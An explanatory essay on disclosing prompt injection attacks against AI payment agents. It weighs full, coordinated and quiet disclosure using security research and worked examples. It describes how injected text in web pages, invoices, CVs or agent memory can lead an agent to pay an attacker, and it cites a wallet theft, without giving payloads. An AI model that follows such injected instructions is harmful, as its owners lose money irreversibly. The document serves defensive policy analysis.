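# Publishing prompt injection attacks that steal money from AI agents: what disclosure does for defenders and attackers

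## Agents that can pay, prompt injection and the forms of disclosure

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works towards a goal by choosing and carrying out actions such as opening web pages, running code or sending messages. A payment agent is an AI agent that can move money through a wallet, card, bank account or payment protocol. Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. An attacker can use it on a payment agent to steal money. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, someone used prompt injection to take tokens worth roughly $150,000 to $200,000 from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot on X.

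People who discover such an attack must decide how much of it to publish, when, and whom to tell first. A detailed report can help defenders fix the flaw but also help thieves exploit it. Security researchers have argued over this choice for ordinary software for decades. The problem is worse with payment agents, because nobody knows how to remove the underlying weakness completely and the money may be gone within seconds.

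### What a payment agent does

An everyday example is a coding agent that buys what a developer's program needs. Cloudflare, which hosts and protects websites, built a system for this with the payment company Stripe (Cloudflare, 2026). A developer who has signed in to Stripe asks an agent to build an application and put it online at a new web address. The agent picks the services it needs from a catalogue. Stripe vouches for the developer's identity, and Cloudflare opens an account if the developer has none. Stripe then sends Cloudflare a payment token, which Cloudflare can use to bill the customer without the card number, and the agent registers the domain and launches the application. The developer only has to grant permission and accept Cloudflare's terms. The agent never receives the card number, and by default it can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider. Stripe has since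 extended the scheme to 49 providers and lets developers set a separate cap for each (Banna, *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*).

An agent can have its own cryptocurrency wallet. Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, launched wallets for agents in February 2026. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) describes an agent that compares investments, finds a better return at three in the morning and moves the money there. Nobody has to approve the move because the owner set the permissions in advance. The owner can limit each payment and the total for a session. Coinbase also keeps the private key, the secret number that authorises transfers, out of the language model's reach. A deceived model therefore cannot reveal the key, but it can still request any payment within the limits.

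These wallets pay through x402, an open protocol that Coinbase created. It had handled more than 50 million transactions by the time of the launch. When an agent requests something from a website, such as market data, the site returns a price and machine-readable payment instructions. The agent then pays and repeats its request.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of autonomy for payment agents in *SoK*, a survey of security in commerce by AI agents. At Level 0 the agent only gives advice. At Level 1 it makes types of payments that a person has approved in advance, within strict limits. At Level 2 it carries out a broad range of transactions under a policy, and people review its work periodically. At Level 3 it runs a whole portfolio, and people set only the goals and constraints. Their term "autonomous financial agent" excludes systems that need a person's approval for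 each transaction.

"Payment agent" is the wider term and includes agents that must ask before they pay. One example is ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI began to offer to some US subscribers on 13 November 2026. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card before every purchase and approves it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a similar check. The card network issues a substitute card number only after this approval. The review stops a theft if the person notices a problem with the order. The approval requirement may also be temporary. Users of Stripe's wallet for agents must currently approve each request, but Hill writes in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that the company plans to let people choose when an agent may pay without asking.

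### Why a model can take text for an instruction

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page that the agent has just opened as one run of text. This text is held in the context window, which the model uses to predict its next word. Developers can put markers around the web page and label it untrusted. Such labels help, and a model can learn to respect them, but nothing guarantees that it will. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), they do not create a hard security boundary.

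In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre, compared prompt injection with an older attack in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a website, and the database runs them. Programmers can stop this for good by passing the visitor's input to the database separately from the command, so that the database never runs the input. A language model has no separate channel for input. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens before it, whoever wrote them. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

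Current language models put instructions and data through the same embedding, which turns each token into a list of numbers. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that no such model can prevent prompt injection perfectly unless its architecture enforces a separation between instructions and data. Better training can still make attacks fail more often, and a fixed rule outside the model, such as a list of approved payees, can block a payment that the model requests because of an injection. David C recommends fixed rules of this kind because an attacker who confuses the model can misuse any tool it is able to call. David C also warns that attackers can evade filters for known phrases by rewording.

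An attacker's text can reach the model by three routes. In direct injection, the case that *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) covers, the attacker is a user of the system and types the instructions into it. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in material that the agent reads while working, such as a web page or email, and needs no access to the agent. In stored-memory injection, the text gets into the notes that an agent keeps between sessions, so it can affect a payment long after the agent first read it.

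David C illustrates indirect prompt injection with a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate adds a line to a CV that addresses the model, and the model recommends the candidate. He also passes on a rule for designers that a model should have no more power while it processes someone's text than that person has. Under this rule, a model that reads email from strangers would have no access to sensitive tools. The rule is awkward for a shopping agent, because its job is to read strangers' pages and then pay one of those strangers.

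### What money changes

An attacker who makes an agent pay them has the money as soon as the payment settles, whereas someone who steals data through a software flaw still has to sell the data or extort its owner.

Whether the victim can get the money back depends on how the agent paid. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warns that cryptocurrency payments typically can't be reversed and lack the legal protections of credit and debit cards. Payments under x402, a protocol for agents, are also irreversible and settle in about a second, according to x402's *FAQ*. A refund requires the seller to make a new transfer to the buyer. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo designed, has no refund procedure of its own either. In a one-time charge the money moves at once, and MPP's *Refunds* leaves it to the seller to send it back. Neither protocol's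 refunds help a buyer when the seller is the thief.

Card payments give the victim a better chance of getting the money back, because the card company has a process for disputes. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises that purchases through its wallet keep the card's existing protections "for eligible disputes". It is less clear how a card company would treat a purchase that a deceived agent proposed and the agent's owner approved with a fingerprint. Protection for bank payments varies. The NCLC, a US consumer law organisation, points out that wire transfers generally have weaker protection than other electronic transfers.

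Spending caps limit how much each victim can lose. Under Stripe's default limit for coding agents, a thief who controlled one provider account could take $100 a month from a developer. But one web page can attack every agent that reads it, and a thousand victims would together lose $100,000 a month. The seriousness of a flaw therefore depends on how many agents share it as well as on how much each can spend.

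### Full disclosure, coordinated disclosure and the quiet fix

Under full disclosure, the finder of a flaw publishes all details at once, whether or not a fix exists. The vendor, the firm that makes the product, usually gets less than a day's warning or none, according to *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). Under coordinated disclosure, the finder first reports privately to the vendor, and publication follows after a fix or an agreed deadline. CERT/CC, which has mediated between finders and vendors since 1988, prefers coordinated disclosure. It holds that users deserve to know about flaws in what they use, but that hasty publication leaves them open to attack. If the finder and vendor cannot agree on a date, the finder may publish everything anyway.

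A quiet fix is a repair that a vendor makes without announcing that a flaw existed. An advisory is a vendor's public notice of a flaw, the versions affected and the remedy. A CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which security tools use to flag affected products. Firms that install software on their own machines rely on advisories and CVEs because a repair does nothing until they install it. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) notes that installation often takes a while, whereas the provider of an online service can usually repair it quickly for most customers. A quiet fix to an online payment agent may therefore protect its users from then on, but it gives them no reason to check for earlier payments that they never wanted.

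Researchers measure the race between repair and attack by the time to exploit, which is the number of days from a patch or public notice to the first known attack. The number is negative if the attack came first.

### Six levels of detail

The choice between full and coordinated disclosure is mostly about timing. Whoever discloses an attack must also decide how much to reveal. CERT/CC observes that practice varies greatly, from a general warning about a piece of software to a working example of the attack. Six levels of detail cover that range. The examples for each level use an imaginary agent called Billwren, which reads a small firm's invoices and pays them.

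1. Existence: the public learns that there is a flaw. "Some agents that pay invoices have a weakness that could cost their owners money."
2. Affected product: "The weakness is in Billwren, versions 2.0 to 2.3."
3. Remedy: "Install version 2.4. Until you have done so, approve every new payee yourself."
4. Indicators and detection rules: an indicator of compromise is a concrete trace of one attacker, such as a domain or wallet address, that defenders can block. A detection rule is the logic by which a defender's system recognises an attack. "Block invoices from billing.example, and raise an alarm if Billwren pays an account that is missing from the supplier list."
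5. Attack pattern: a general description of how a class of attacks works, without a working payload. "Text in an invoice can lead Billwren to treat a stranger as an existing supplier."
6. Payload: the exact text or code that carries out the attack. For Billwren this would be the full wording of an invoice that works, which any reader could copy and send.

The levels are ordered roughly by how useful they are to a thief, though a precise detection rule may reveal more than a vague attack pattern. A publisher can also skip levels. For example, a vendor that quietly fixes a flaw supplies the remedy without disclosing that the flaw existed. An advisory often stops at the third level.

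### Who can act on a publication

The model maker, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, can train the model to resist an attack. Actual payloads are valuable for this training, and the model maker can receive them privately. The company that makes the agent software decides what the model reads, which tools it can use and when it must ask a person, so that company can often block an attack pattern without changing the model.

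The wallet or payment provider can refuse the transfer. Reppel and Nickerson describe automatic screening that blocks high-risk transactions. A thief's wallet address is more useful to such a system than an account of how the injection worked. But Pogorelec reports that merchants' fraud systems may already reject legitimate purchases by agents, and OpenAI is working with four fraud-prevention firms on the problem.

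The person or firm running the agent can install an update, lower a limit or switch the agent off, and needs to know which product is affected and what the remedy is. Only the owner can use some of these controls. According to Coinbase's documentation for one set of its wallet tools, an agent cannot change its own spending limits, and it can pay for x402 services but cannot send funds to an arbitrary address. The library that Reppel and Nickerson present does include a function for sending money, so an owner has to check which version the agent uses.

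One company may fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and its wallet. In other cases the flaw lies in how different companies' systems work together. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), which examined x402, MPP and two other protocols, found that individually valid steps can combine into an inconsistent authorisation or payment. CERT/CC raises the same difficulty for blockchains, where there may be no single vendor to fix a problem, and for machine learning, where a weakness may belong to a method that many products share. The finder of such a flaw has no obvious recipient for a private report, and a public report may be the only way to reach everyone who could act.

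The disclosed information also reaches attackers, who can use nearly all of it. They can reuse the payload instead of devising one, and use the attack pattern as a starting point. Owners need the name of the affected product and its vulnerable versions to protect themselves, but attackers can use the same details to choose which agents to target.

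## When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Attackers read the same publications as defenders, so publishing an attack reduces theft only if it helps defenders more. Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counsellor for privacy in the Clinton administration, modelled this balance in 2004. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of his article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he compared how much a disclosure helps attackers, by pointing out a weakness they would have missed, with how much it helps defenders, by teaching them a repair or alerting more of them to the problem. Each effect can be low or high, which makes four cases.

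| Swire's case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Example with a payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | A setting that owners can switch on today to block a known attack |
| Military | High | Low | A payload for a flaw that nobody can repair |
| Information sharing | High | High | A payload that model makers need for training and thieves could copy |
| Public domain | Low | Low | A general warning that agents can be deceived |

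Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out that the model rates its factors as high or low without quantifying them.

Swire (2001) wanted to explain why programmers distrust secrecy and soldiers rely on it. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of the theory, compares a secret defence to a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser may fall into it once, but anyone who survives or watches will walk round it and can tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore works well against a first attack but badly when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn, as they can with software that thousands of firms use. A payment agent that anyone can sign up for has the same problem, because a thief can test different wordings on their own account before using one on a stranger's.

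*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) identifies the factors that determine how much publication helps attackers and defenders. Its framework concerns AI research that could be misused, but most of it applies to payment agents. The most important factors are whether thieves already know the method, whether they can use it, whether defenders can act on it, and whether a lasting fix exists.

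### What thieves already know

Publication does little harm if thieves already have the method or would soon find it, either on their own or from each other. Researchers sometimes also argue that another team will soon publish the same result anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every team could use it. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

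The best-known argument against disclosure starts from the possibility that attackers will never find the flaw. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, imagines a researcher who is the first person anywhere to discover a flaw in widely used software. If the researcher discloses it, attackers learn of it and break into machines whose owners have not yet installed the fix. Rescorla calls the cost of these break-ins C_pub. If the researcher stays silent, there is a probability p_r that attackers rediscover the flaw. They then exploit it privately for a while, at a cost of C_priv, until the public finds out and the cost C_pub follows as well. Disclosure lowers the expected cost only if

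p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If private exploitation would cost 10 and public exploitation 30, for example, the chance of rediscovery has to exceed 30/40, or 75%.

Rescorla used a public database of flaws to study this probability, p_r. If researchers were using up a program's supply of flaws, they should have found fewer as it aged, and the remaining flaws should have been likely to be rediscovered. The data only very weakly supported such a decline, so Rescorla could not rule out that the supply was practically endless. In that case, p_r would be close to zero and disclosure would nearly always do harm.

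Rescorla also tried the opposite assumption, that attackers eventually find every flaw. This seems to favor disclosure, although people generally prefer a loss in several years to the same loss today. At a discount rate of 3% a year, losses from discovery by attackers would have to be 12% larger than losses from discovery by a researcher for disclosure to be worthwhile. At a rate of 12%, they would have to be 52% larger. He thought even the smaller difference unlikely, because attackers who exploit a flaw on any significant scale soon reveal it. His argument changes if attackers are already using the flaw, since disclosure then has immediate benefits as well as harms.

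In a mailing-list reply to Rescorla, Thor Lancelot Simon wrote that in his experience other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, answered that independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, studied the question and found signs that the supply of flaws in the operating system OpenBSD was declining as researchers found them. A later analysis with more data showed that the decline began later and was slower than Ozment had predicted.

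AI has since made rediscovery much more likely for ordinary software. *Security bugs*, the reporting rules for the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), now requires anyone who found a bug with the help of AI to treat it as public. The kernel's security team has found that several researchers tend to discover such bugs at once, often on the same day. The finder should still not post a reproducer (code that triggers the bug), but only mention that one is available. The Linux developers therefore assume that the flaw's existence will not stay secret, but still think it worthwhile to withhold the working example.

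Schneier (2026), a writer on computer security, expects AI to find more and more flaws and then run out of them, though he does not know how soon. If he is right, the supply of flaws seemed endless to Rescorla because people searched slowly. I don't expect attackers to run out of prompt injection payloads, because they can reword them in countless ways.

 Attack patterns are fewer, and a thief who uses the same AI tools as a researcher may well arrive at the same one.

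*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game between vendors, users and a hacker, and it supports the idea that the case for disclosure depends on whether attackers could rediscover the flaw. In the model, disclosure can be the best policy only if searching for unknown flaws takes the hacker little effort. If searching takes a lot of effort, the announcement saves the hacker that work.

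### What thieves can do with it

Shevlane and Dafoe place the thieves who gain most from a publication in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to apply the method but could not have discovered it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the publisher reveals. An attack pattern mainly helps people who can build a payload from a description. A finished payload also helps people with hardly any skill, especially if it is ordinary text that they can copy.

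This is a reason to publish the pattern and withhold the payload, but AI may be narrowing the difference between the two. Schneier says AI systems are good at working out how to exploit a flaw from the patch that fixes it, so attackers can have a working exploit as soon as the update appears. A model that can do this may also be able to turn a description of an injection into a working one. The Linux rule still makes sense if that step takes some thieves time or effort.

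Defensive knowledge can help thieves too. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. Its developers also built a detector, and when they used it to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. A thief with a copy of a prompt injection detector can filter attacks the same way before sending them.

### What defenders can do with it

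Swire's model supports disclosure when a system has many outside users, when nobody can notify only the friendly ones, and when no authority can make them adopt a defence. An army can secretly order every base to adopt one, but the maker of an agent that small firms run on their own computers can't compel those firms and may not even know who they are. A public notice is then the practical way to reach them. The argument is much weaker for a payload that the finder can send privately to a few model makers.

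The vendor also needs a reason to act. It pays for the repair, while its customers bear much of the loss from theft, so it may take longer over the repair than they would like. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, which summarises a later article by Swire, says that firms also choose between openness and secrecy for competitive reasons. What they disclose can therefore differ widely from what would be best for everyone.

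Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, treat the deadline as a way to correct the vendor's incentives. The length of the protected period, which is the time a vendor gets before publication, indirectly affects the speed and quality of the vendor's patch. A body such as CERT/CC can therefore use it to reduce the total cost to society. A very long period gives the vendor little reason to hurry, but if the period is too short, publication comes before the patch and leaves customers exposed.

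Disclosure helps defenders less when users install patches slowly. Rescorla argued that automatic updates would lower C_pub and make disclosure more attractive. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* predicts that AI that finds flaws will eventually favour defenders, but expects 2026 and 2027 to be difficult because patches reach users slowly.

### Whether a lasting fix exists

Shevlane and Dafoe think disclosure often works for ordinary software because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and the internet distributes it cheaply. They contrast this with a method a researcher published in 2003 for deriving a building's master key from the key to a single door. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand.

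Many misuses of AI resemble the locks more than the software. In one case that Shevlane and Dafoe describe, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and hard to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this will happen more often than it does with publishing in computer security.

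That conclusion does not transfer directly to payment agents. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about AI as the attacker's tool, whereas in prompt injection the AI system is the target, and its maker can change it centrally. But they also ask whether a weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system", and prompt injection probably is. Fixed rules outside the model can block some thefts, but the model can still be deceived. Swire's 2001 draft argues that once defenders have patched all they can, disclosing a remaining flaw informs more attackers without improving the defence, so secrecy may be the rational choice.

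### A simple test

A comparison of two products brings the four questions together. Publication reduces theft when

a1 × T1 < a0 × T0

If nobody publishes the method, thieves commit a0 thefts a week for T0 weeks. After publication, they commit a1 thefts a week for T1 weeks. What thieves know and can do determines how far a1 exceeds a0. What defenders can do, and whether a fix exists, determines how far T1 falls below T0.

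Suppose thieves steal money twice a week through a flaw in Billwren, the imaginary agent that pays invoices. Its maker will shut down the vulnerable version in 20 weeks whether or not the flaw is published. If the flaw stays secret, there will be 2 × 20 = 40 thefts. Publication raises the rate to 10 a week. If every owner has the fix after three weeks, there will be 10 × 3 = 30 thefts, so publication prevents 10. If the fix takes eight weeks, there will be 80 thefts, twice as many as under secrecy. If it takes four weeks, the totals are equal. These numbers are invented, but the relation between them is general. If publication makes theft five times as frequent, it reduces the total only if it cuts the duration to less than a fifth.

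Rescorla's case fits the same test. If thieves don't know of the flaw and have only a one-in-ten chance of finding it, secrecy leads to at most 4 expected thefts instead of 40. Publishing the flaw when the fix takes three weeks would add at least 26 expected thefts.

#### Owners who never update

Suppose that after three weeks the fix is ready and 90% of owners have installed it, but the other 10% never do. If thefts fall in proportion to the number of vulnerable agents, one theft a week continues for the remaining 17 weeks. The total is 30 + 17 = 47 thefts, more than under secrecy. Publication leads to fewer thefts than secrecy only if fewer than about 6% of owners fail to update. The true limit may be lower, since thieves can concentrate on the agents that remain vulnerable.

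#### No complete fix

If the only remedy is to reduce the agent's power to pay, some thefts will continue however diligent the owners are. Suppose Billwren's owners start approving every new payee themselves, and this stops nine thefts in ten. If they take three weeks to do it, the total is again 47. But changing a setting needs no new software, so owners may be able to act sooner. If they do it within one week, there are 10 thefts in that week and 19 in the following 19 weeks, for a total of 29. A partial remedy that owners can apply within a week can therefore do slightly better than a complete fix that takes three weeks. Its lasting drawback is that honest new suppliers have to wait for a person to approve them.

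With no remedy at all, publication would leave T1 at 20 weeks and lead to 200 thefts.

#### Telling the vendor first

In this example, the three-week fix takes two weeks to write and one to install. If the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes when the fix is ready, thefts stay at two a week while the vendor writes the fix and rise to 10 only in the week of installation. The total is 2 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 14 thefts, compared with 30 for immediate publication. For the eight-week fix, which takes seven weeks to write, the total is 24 instead of 80, so private notice prevents more thefts when the fix takes longer to write.

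A deadline can lower the total number of thefts further or raise it. If it makes a vendor finish in two weeks instead of seven, it prevents 10 thefts. But suppose the finder publishes after four weeks and the vendor still needs all seven. There are then 8 thefts before publication and 40 in the four weeks until owners have the fix. The total of 48 is twice what it would have been if the finder had waited for the fix. The threat of publication can therefore reduce thefts by speeding up the vendor, but carrying it out before the fix is ready increases them. Arora and colleagues analyse this trade-off in the protected period.

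A quiet fix can do even better, but only if thieves don't notice it. If owners then install it with their routine updates over four weeks, there are 2 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 12 thefts. If thieves work out the flaw from the patch, as Schneier expects, the rate rises to 10 a week. Owners still take four weeks because they have been given no reason to hurry, and the total is 2 × 2 + 10 × 4 = 44. This danger is smaller for an agent that runs only on the vendor's servers, because thieves do not receive the patch.

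### What the test leaves out

The test measures the number of thefts but not the amount stolen. Rescorla expects attackers who keep a flaw secret to prefer valuable targets, while an automated attack after publication hits large and small targets alike. If Billwren's 40 secret thefts took $5,000 each, they would total $200,000, while 80 thefts of $500 after publication would total $40,000. Publication would then be better even with the eight-week fix. Similarly, an owner who lowers a spending limit may lose less money even if no thefts are prevented.

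It also covers only one product. Thieves may try a method published for Billwren on other agents that share its weakness, and those thefts should be counted among the effects of publication. So should any benefit to the makers of the other agents, who can check their own products and design later ones differently. Ariel Waissbein argued against Rescorla in 2004 that the good comes when the security community learns from its mistakes and finds conclusive solutions to whole classes of problem. Such a lesson could outweigh many thefts, but its value is hard to express as a weekly rate.

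The hardest number to obtain is often a0. Owners may not notice that an agent has paid a thief, so a finder who has heard of no thefts cannot be sure that none happened. Rescorla advised researchers to act as if they were the first to find a flaw unless they had evidence that someone else had found it earlier, which favours silence. The Linux developers now assume the opposite about any bug that AI helped to find.

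## What research on software disclosure shows

Whether publication reduces theft depends on how much it speeds up repairs and how much it speeds up attackers. Payment agents are too new for good data on either effect, but researchers have studied both in ordinary software since the early 2000s. Their results suggest that disclosure leads vendors to release patches sooner and attracts attackers, but does little to get customers to install those patches sooner.

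None of these studies is an experiment. The people who found the flaws chose which ones to publish, so the published flaws may have differed from the others from the start. For example, if finders report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first, private reporting will seem to bring faster fixes than publication does, even if publicity makes vendors hurry.

### How vendors respond

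Ashish Arora and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University produced the best-known evidence on vendors. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined records from CERT/CC with those of SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws. It defined disclosure as publication before the vendor had issued a patch. It estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than others. Vendors were slower when CERT/CC had not handled the flaw, perhaps because CERT/CC had better contacts with them and provided useful analysis.

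The 137% is an increase in roughly the chance that a patch appears on a given day if none has appeared so far, rather than in the share of flaws that have a patch. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), the journal version, calls this the "instantaneous probability" of a patch. It reports that disclosure raised it nearly two and a half times, which agrees with the earlier figure because a 137% increase multiplies a number by 2.37. If a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing the patch on any given day, disclosure would raise the chance to 2.37% and cut the average wait from 100 days to 42. The journal version also reports consistent results from a second public data set.

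In *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (The Shape of Code, 2016), Derek Jones, who writes about evidence in software engineering, later analysed data that Arora's team had released. Contrary to popular belief, the raw figures for 2001 to 2003 showed that publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than privately reported ones. Jones suspected that finders had kept the severe flaws private, so he fitted a model that allowed for severity, year and type of vendor. He concluded that patches took 35% longer after private reports, though he called the model's fit very poor. A revised model put the difference at 63%.

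Jones appears to have read his result backwards. In the kind of model he used, a positive coefficient means that the patch comes sooner. His coefficients for open-source software and severity are positive, which matches Arora's finding that both were associated with faster patches. The average coefficient for private reporting is also positive. If Jones labelled his data as he describes, private reports got patches sooner in 2001 and 2002, and public reports got them sooner only in 2003. His analysis therefore does not confirm the 2006 result, but it does show how much the estimated effect of disclosure can depend on the year and on the adjustment for severity.

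The evidence that disclosure speeds up vendors comes mainly from one research group, and the data are more than twenty years old. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004), a working paper from the same group, reported that vendors responded quickly to instant disclosure but that attacks also became more frequent, though they declined over time.

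### When exploit code comes before the patch

Publishing a flaw can mean describing it or releasing exploit code, which is the software equivalent of a prompt injection payload. Kenna Security, which sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first, commissioned a series of studies relevant to the release of exploit code. Kenna collected the data, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analysed them.

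Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020) examined the more than 18,000 flaws that entered the CVE catalogue in 2019. Six sources of data showed that attackers had tried to exploit 473 of them by the middle of 2020. Only 6% of those 473 flaws led to attacks on more than one organisation in a hundred.

For each flaw, the analysts plotted the spread of attacks and the progress of repairs. They considered attackers to have the advantage while attacks were spreading faster than repairs. Over about 15 months, attackers had the advantage for nine months and defenders for six. When someone had published exploit code before the patch, attacks came 47 days earlier on average, and attackers had the advantage for 12 months. Organisations also took somewhat longer to repair these flaws.

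The analysts counted from the release of the patch, so the 47 days measure how much less time customers had to install it. The figure doesn't show that attackers became quicker. Suppose attackers always need 30 days to start using published exploit code. Attacks then begin 50 days after the patch if the code appears 20 days after it, but only 10 days after the patch if the code appears 20 days before it. The 40-day difference comes entirely from when the code was published.

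There are two other reasons for caution. Attackers had exploited all 473 flaws, so the comparison cannot show whether early exploit code leads to attacks that would otherwise never have happened. Also, finders sometimes publish because the vendor has refused to write a patch or warn anyone, as Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* notes. Such a vendor may also be bad at helping its customers install a patch, which could explain some of the slow repairs.

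Volume 6 offered three possible explanations of the pattern. Early exploit code might prompt earlier repairs, help security firms notice attacks that were already happening, or help attackers. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) tested these explanations using almost 60,000 flaws from 2017 to 2020 and repair records from nearly 500 organisations. The gap in the timing of attacks was now 98 days. The two curves diverge over time, so a longer study will find a larger gap even if things have not got worse.

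The analysts found no support for the first explanation. In the year after publication, organisations took 63 days on average to repair a flaw if the exploit code came out before the patch, and 53 days if the patch came first. The wait for a patch may account for part of this difference, since the count began when the flaw entered the CVE catalogue.

To test the second explanation, they looked at the release dates of detection signatures, the patterns security products use to recognise an attack. If signatures had merely exposed attacks already under way, detections should have jumped on the day a signature came out. The first known attack fell on that day for 17% of the flaws, but that day accounted for less than 0.2% of all recorded attacks. Signatures also tended to come out later when exploit code preceded the patch, possibly because the early release disrupted cooperation between the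 people who find flaws, vendors and security firms.

That left the third explanation. Flaws with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as exploited flaws without it, and the attacks hit six times as many organisations. Some of this difference must reflect the choice of flaws, because researchers and criminals are both likely to write code for flaws that are common and easy to use. A second problem is that attackers can exploit some flaws, such as SQL injection, without any special code. To address this second problem, the analysts counted only flaws that let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, and the ratio rose to nearly 30.

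The study did not control for how attractive the flaw was to attackers or how the vendor behaved, so Kenna's claim to have ruled out every other explanation for the earlier attacks goes too far. Kenna also had a commercial interest in the result. Customers used its product to see which flaws attackers were likely to exploit, and the advice to companies in the studies is to pay attention to those flaws.

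### How both results can hold

Arora and colleagues found that software vendors release patches faster when vulnerabilities are disclosed, while Kenna and Cyentia found that organizations don't fix vulnerabilities faster when exploit code is published early. The findings are compatible because vendors write patches and other organizations install them, and a vulnerability can be disclosed without publishing exploit code.

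| | Arora and colleagues | Kenna Security |
|---|---|---|
| Whose speed | Vendors that write the patch | Organisations that install it |
| What became public | Information about the flaw | Exploit code |
| Period | Early 2000s | 2017 to 2020 |
| Effect on speed | Faster | None, or slightly slower |

Volume 7's repair figures measure how customers install patches, so they provide little evidence about how soon vendors release them. A vendor may rush out a patch because of bad publicity while its customers install it at their usual pace. Volume 7 nevertheless treats the figures as evidence against the idea that early exploit code makes vendors release patches sooner.

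Subtracting the 29 days that vendors save from the 47 days that attackers gain doesn't give the net effect of disclosure, because the two figures come from different flaws, nearly two decades apart, and are measured from different starting points.

The difference in what became public may matter more than the dates. News that a product has a serious flaw and that its vendor has done nothing for three months can embarrass the vendor, but attackers gain much more from working code than from that news. If most of the pressure on vendors comes from the news, a finder can apply it by naming the product and saying it has a serious flaw, while withholding the payload. None of these studies tested this directly, since none compared vendors' reactions to different levels of detail.

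### How attackers respond

Attacks are hard to measure because many victims never notice them. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, avoided this problem by using honeypots, computers that have no legitimate users and exist to be attacked. They examined traffic from 14 honeypots during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. They searched it for attempts to exploit 328 flaws picked at random from the CVE catalogue, and found attempts on only 44.

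The researchers compared how attacks changed for published flaws and for flaws that were still secret. Publishing a flaw without a patch added about 0.74 attacks a day on each machine. Patching a flaw that was already public removed about 0.48. When a vendor revealed and patched a secret flaw on the same day, attacks rose by about 0.25 a day, although that increase could be due to chance.

These estimates are sensitive to the method. Another of the study's models, which accounts for the time since publication, implies that a patch prevents about 31 attacks a day instead of 0.48. A model that doesn't account for that time implies that patched flaws attract more attacks than published flaws without a patch. Publication leads to more attacks under every method, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. Honeypots also miss attacks that criminals aim at a particular organisation.

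Patches also seem to have helped attackers. The first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, but only 16 days after if a patch was released at the same time. The researchers concluded that attackers learned how a flaw worked from its patch, and could rely on many users not to install it promptly. Releasing a patch without announcing the flaw carries the same risk.

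Honeypots cannot show what happened to real users. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) used records from 11 million computers running Symantec security software to look for zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before its public disclosure. They started with publicly known flaws, identified the malicious files that exploited them, and searched old download records for each file's first appearance. If a file appeared before the flaw was disclosed, they had found a zero-day attack.

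The method found 18 such flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2011, and 11 of them were not previously known to have been attacked before disclosure. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a range of 19 days to 30 months. Attacks on 15 of the 18 flaws reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. One exception was the worm Conficker, which infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it.

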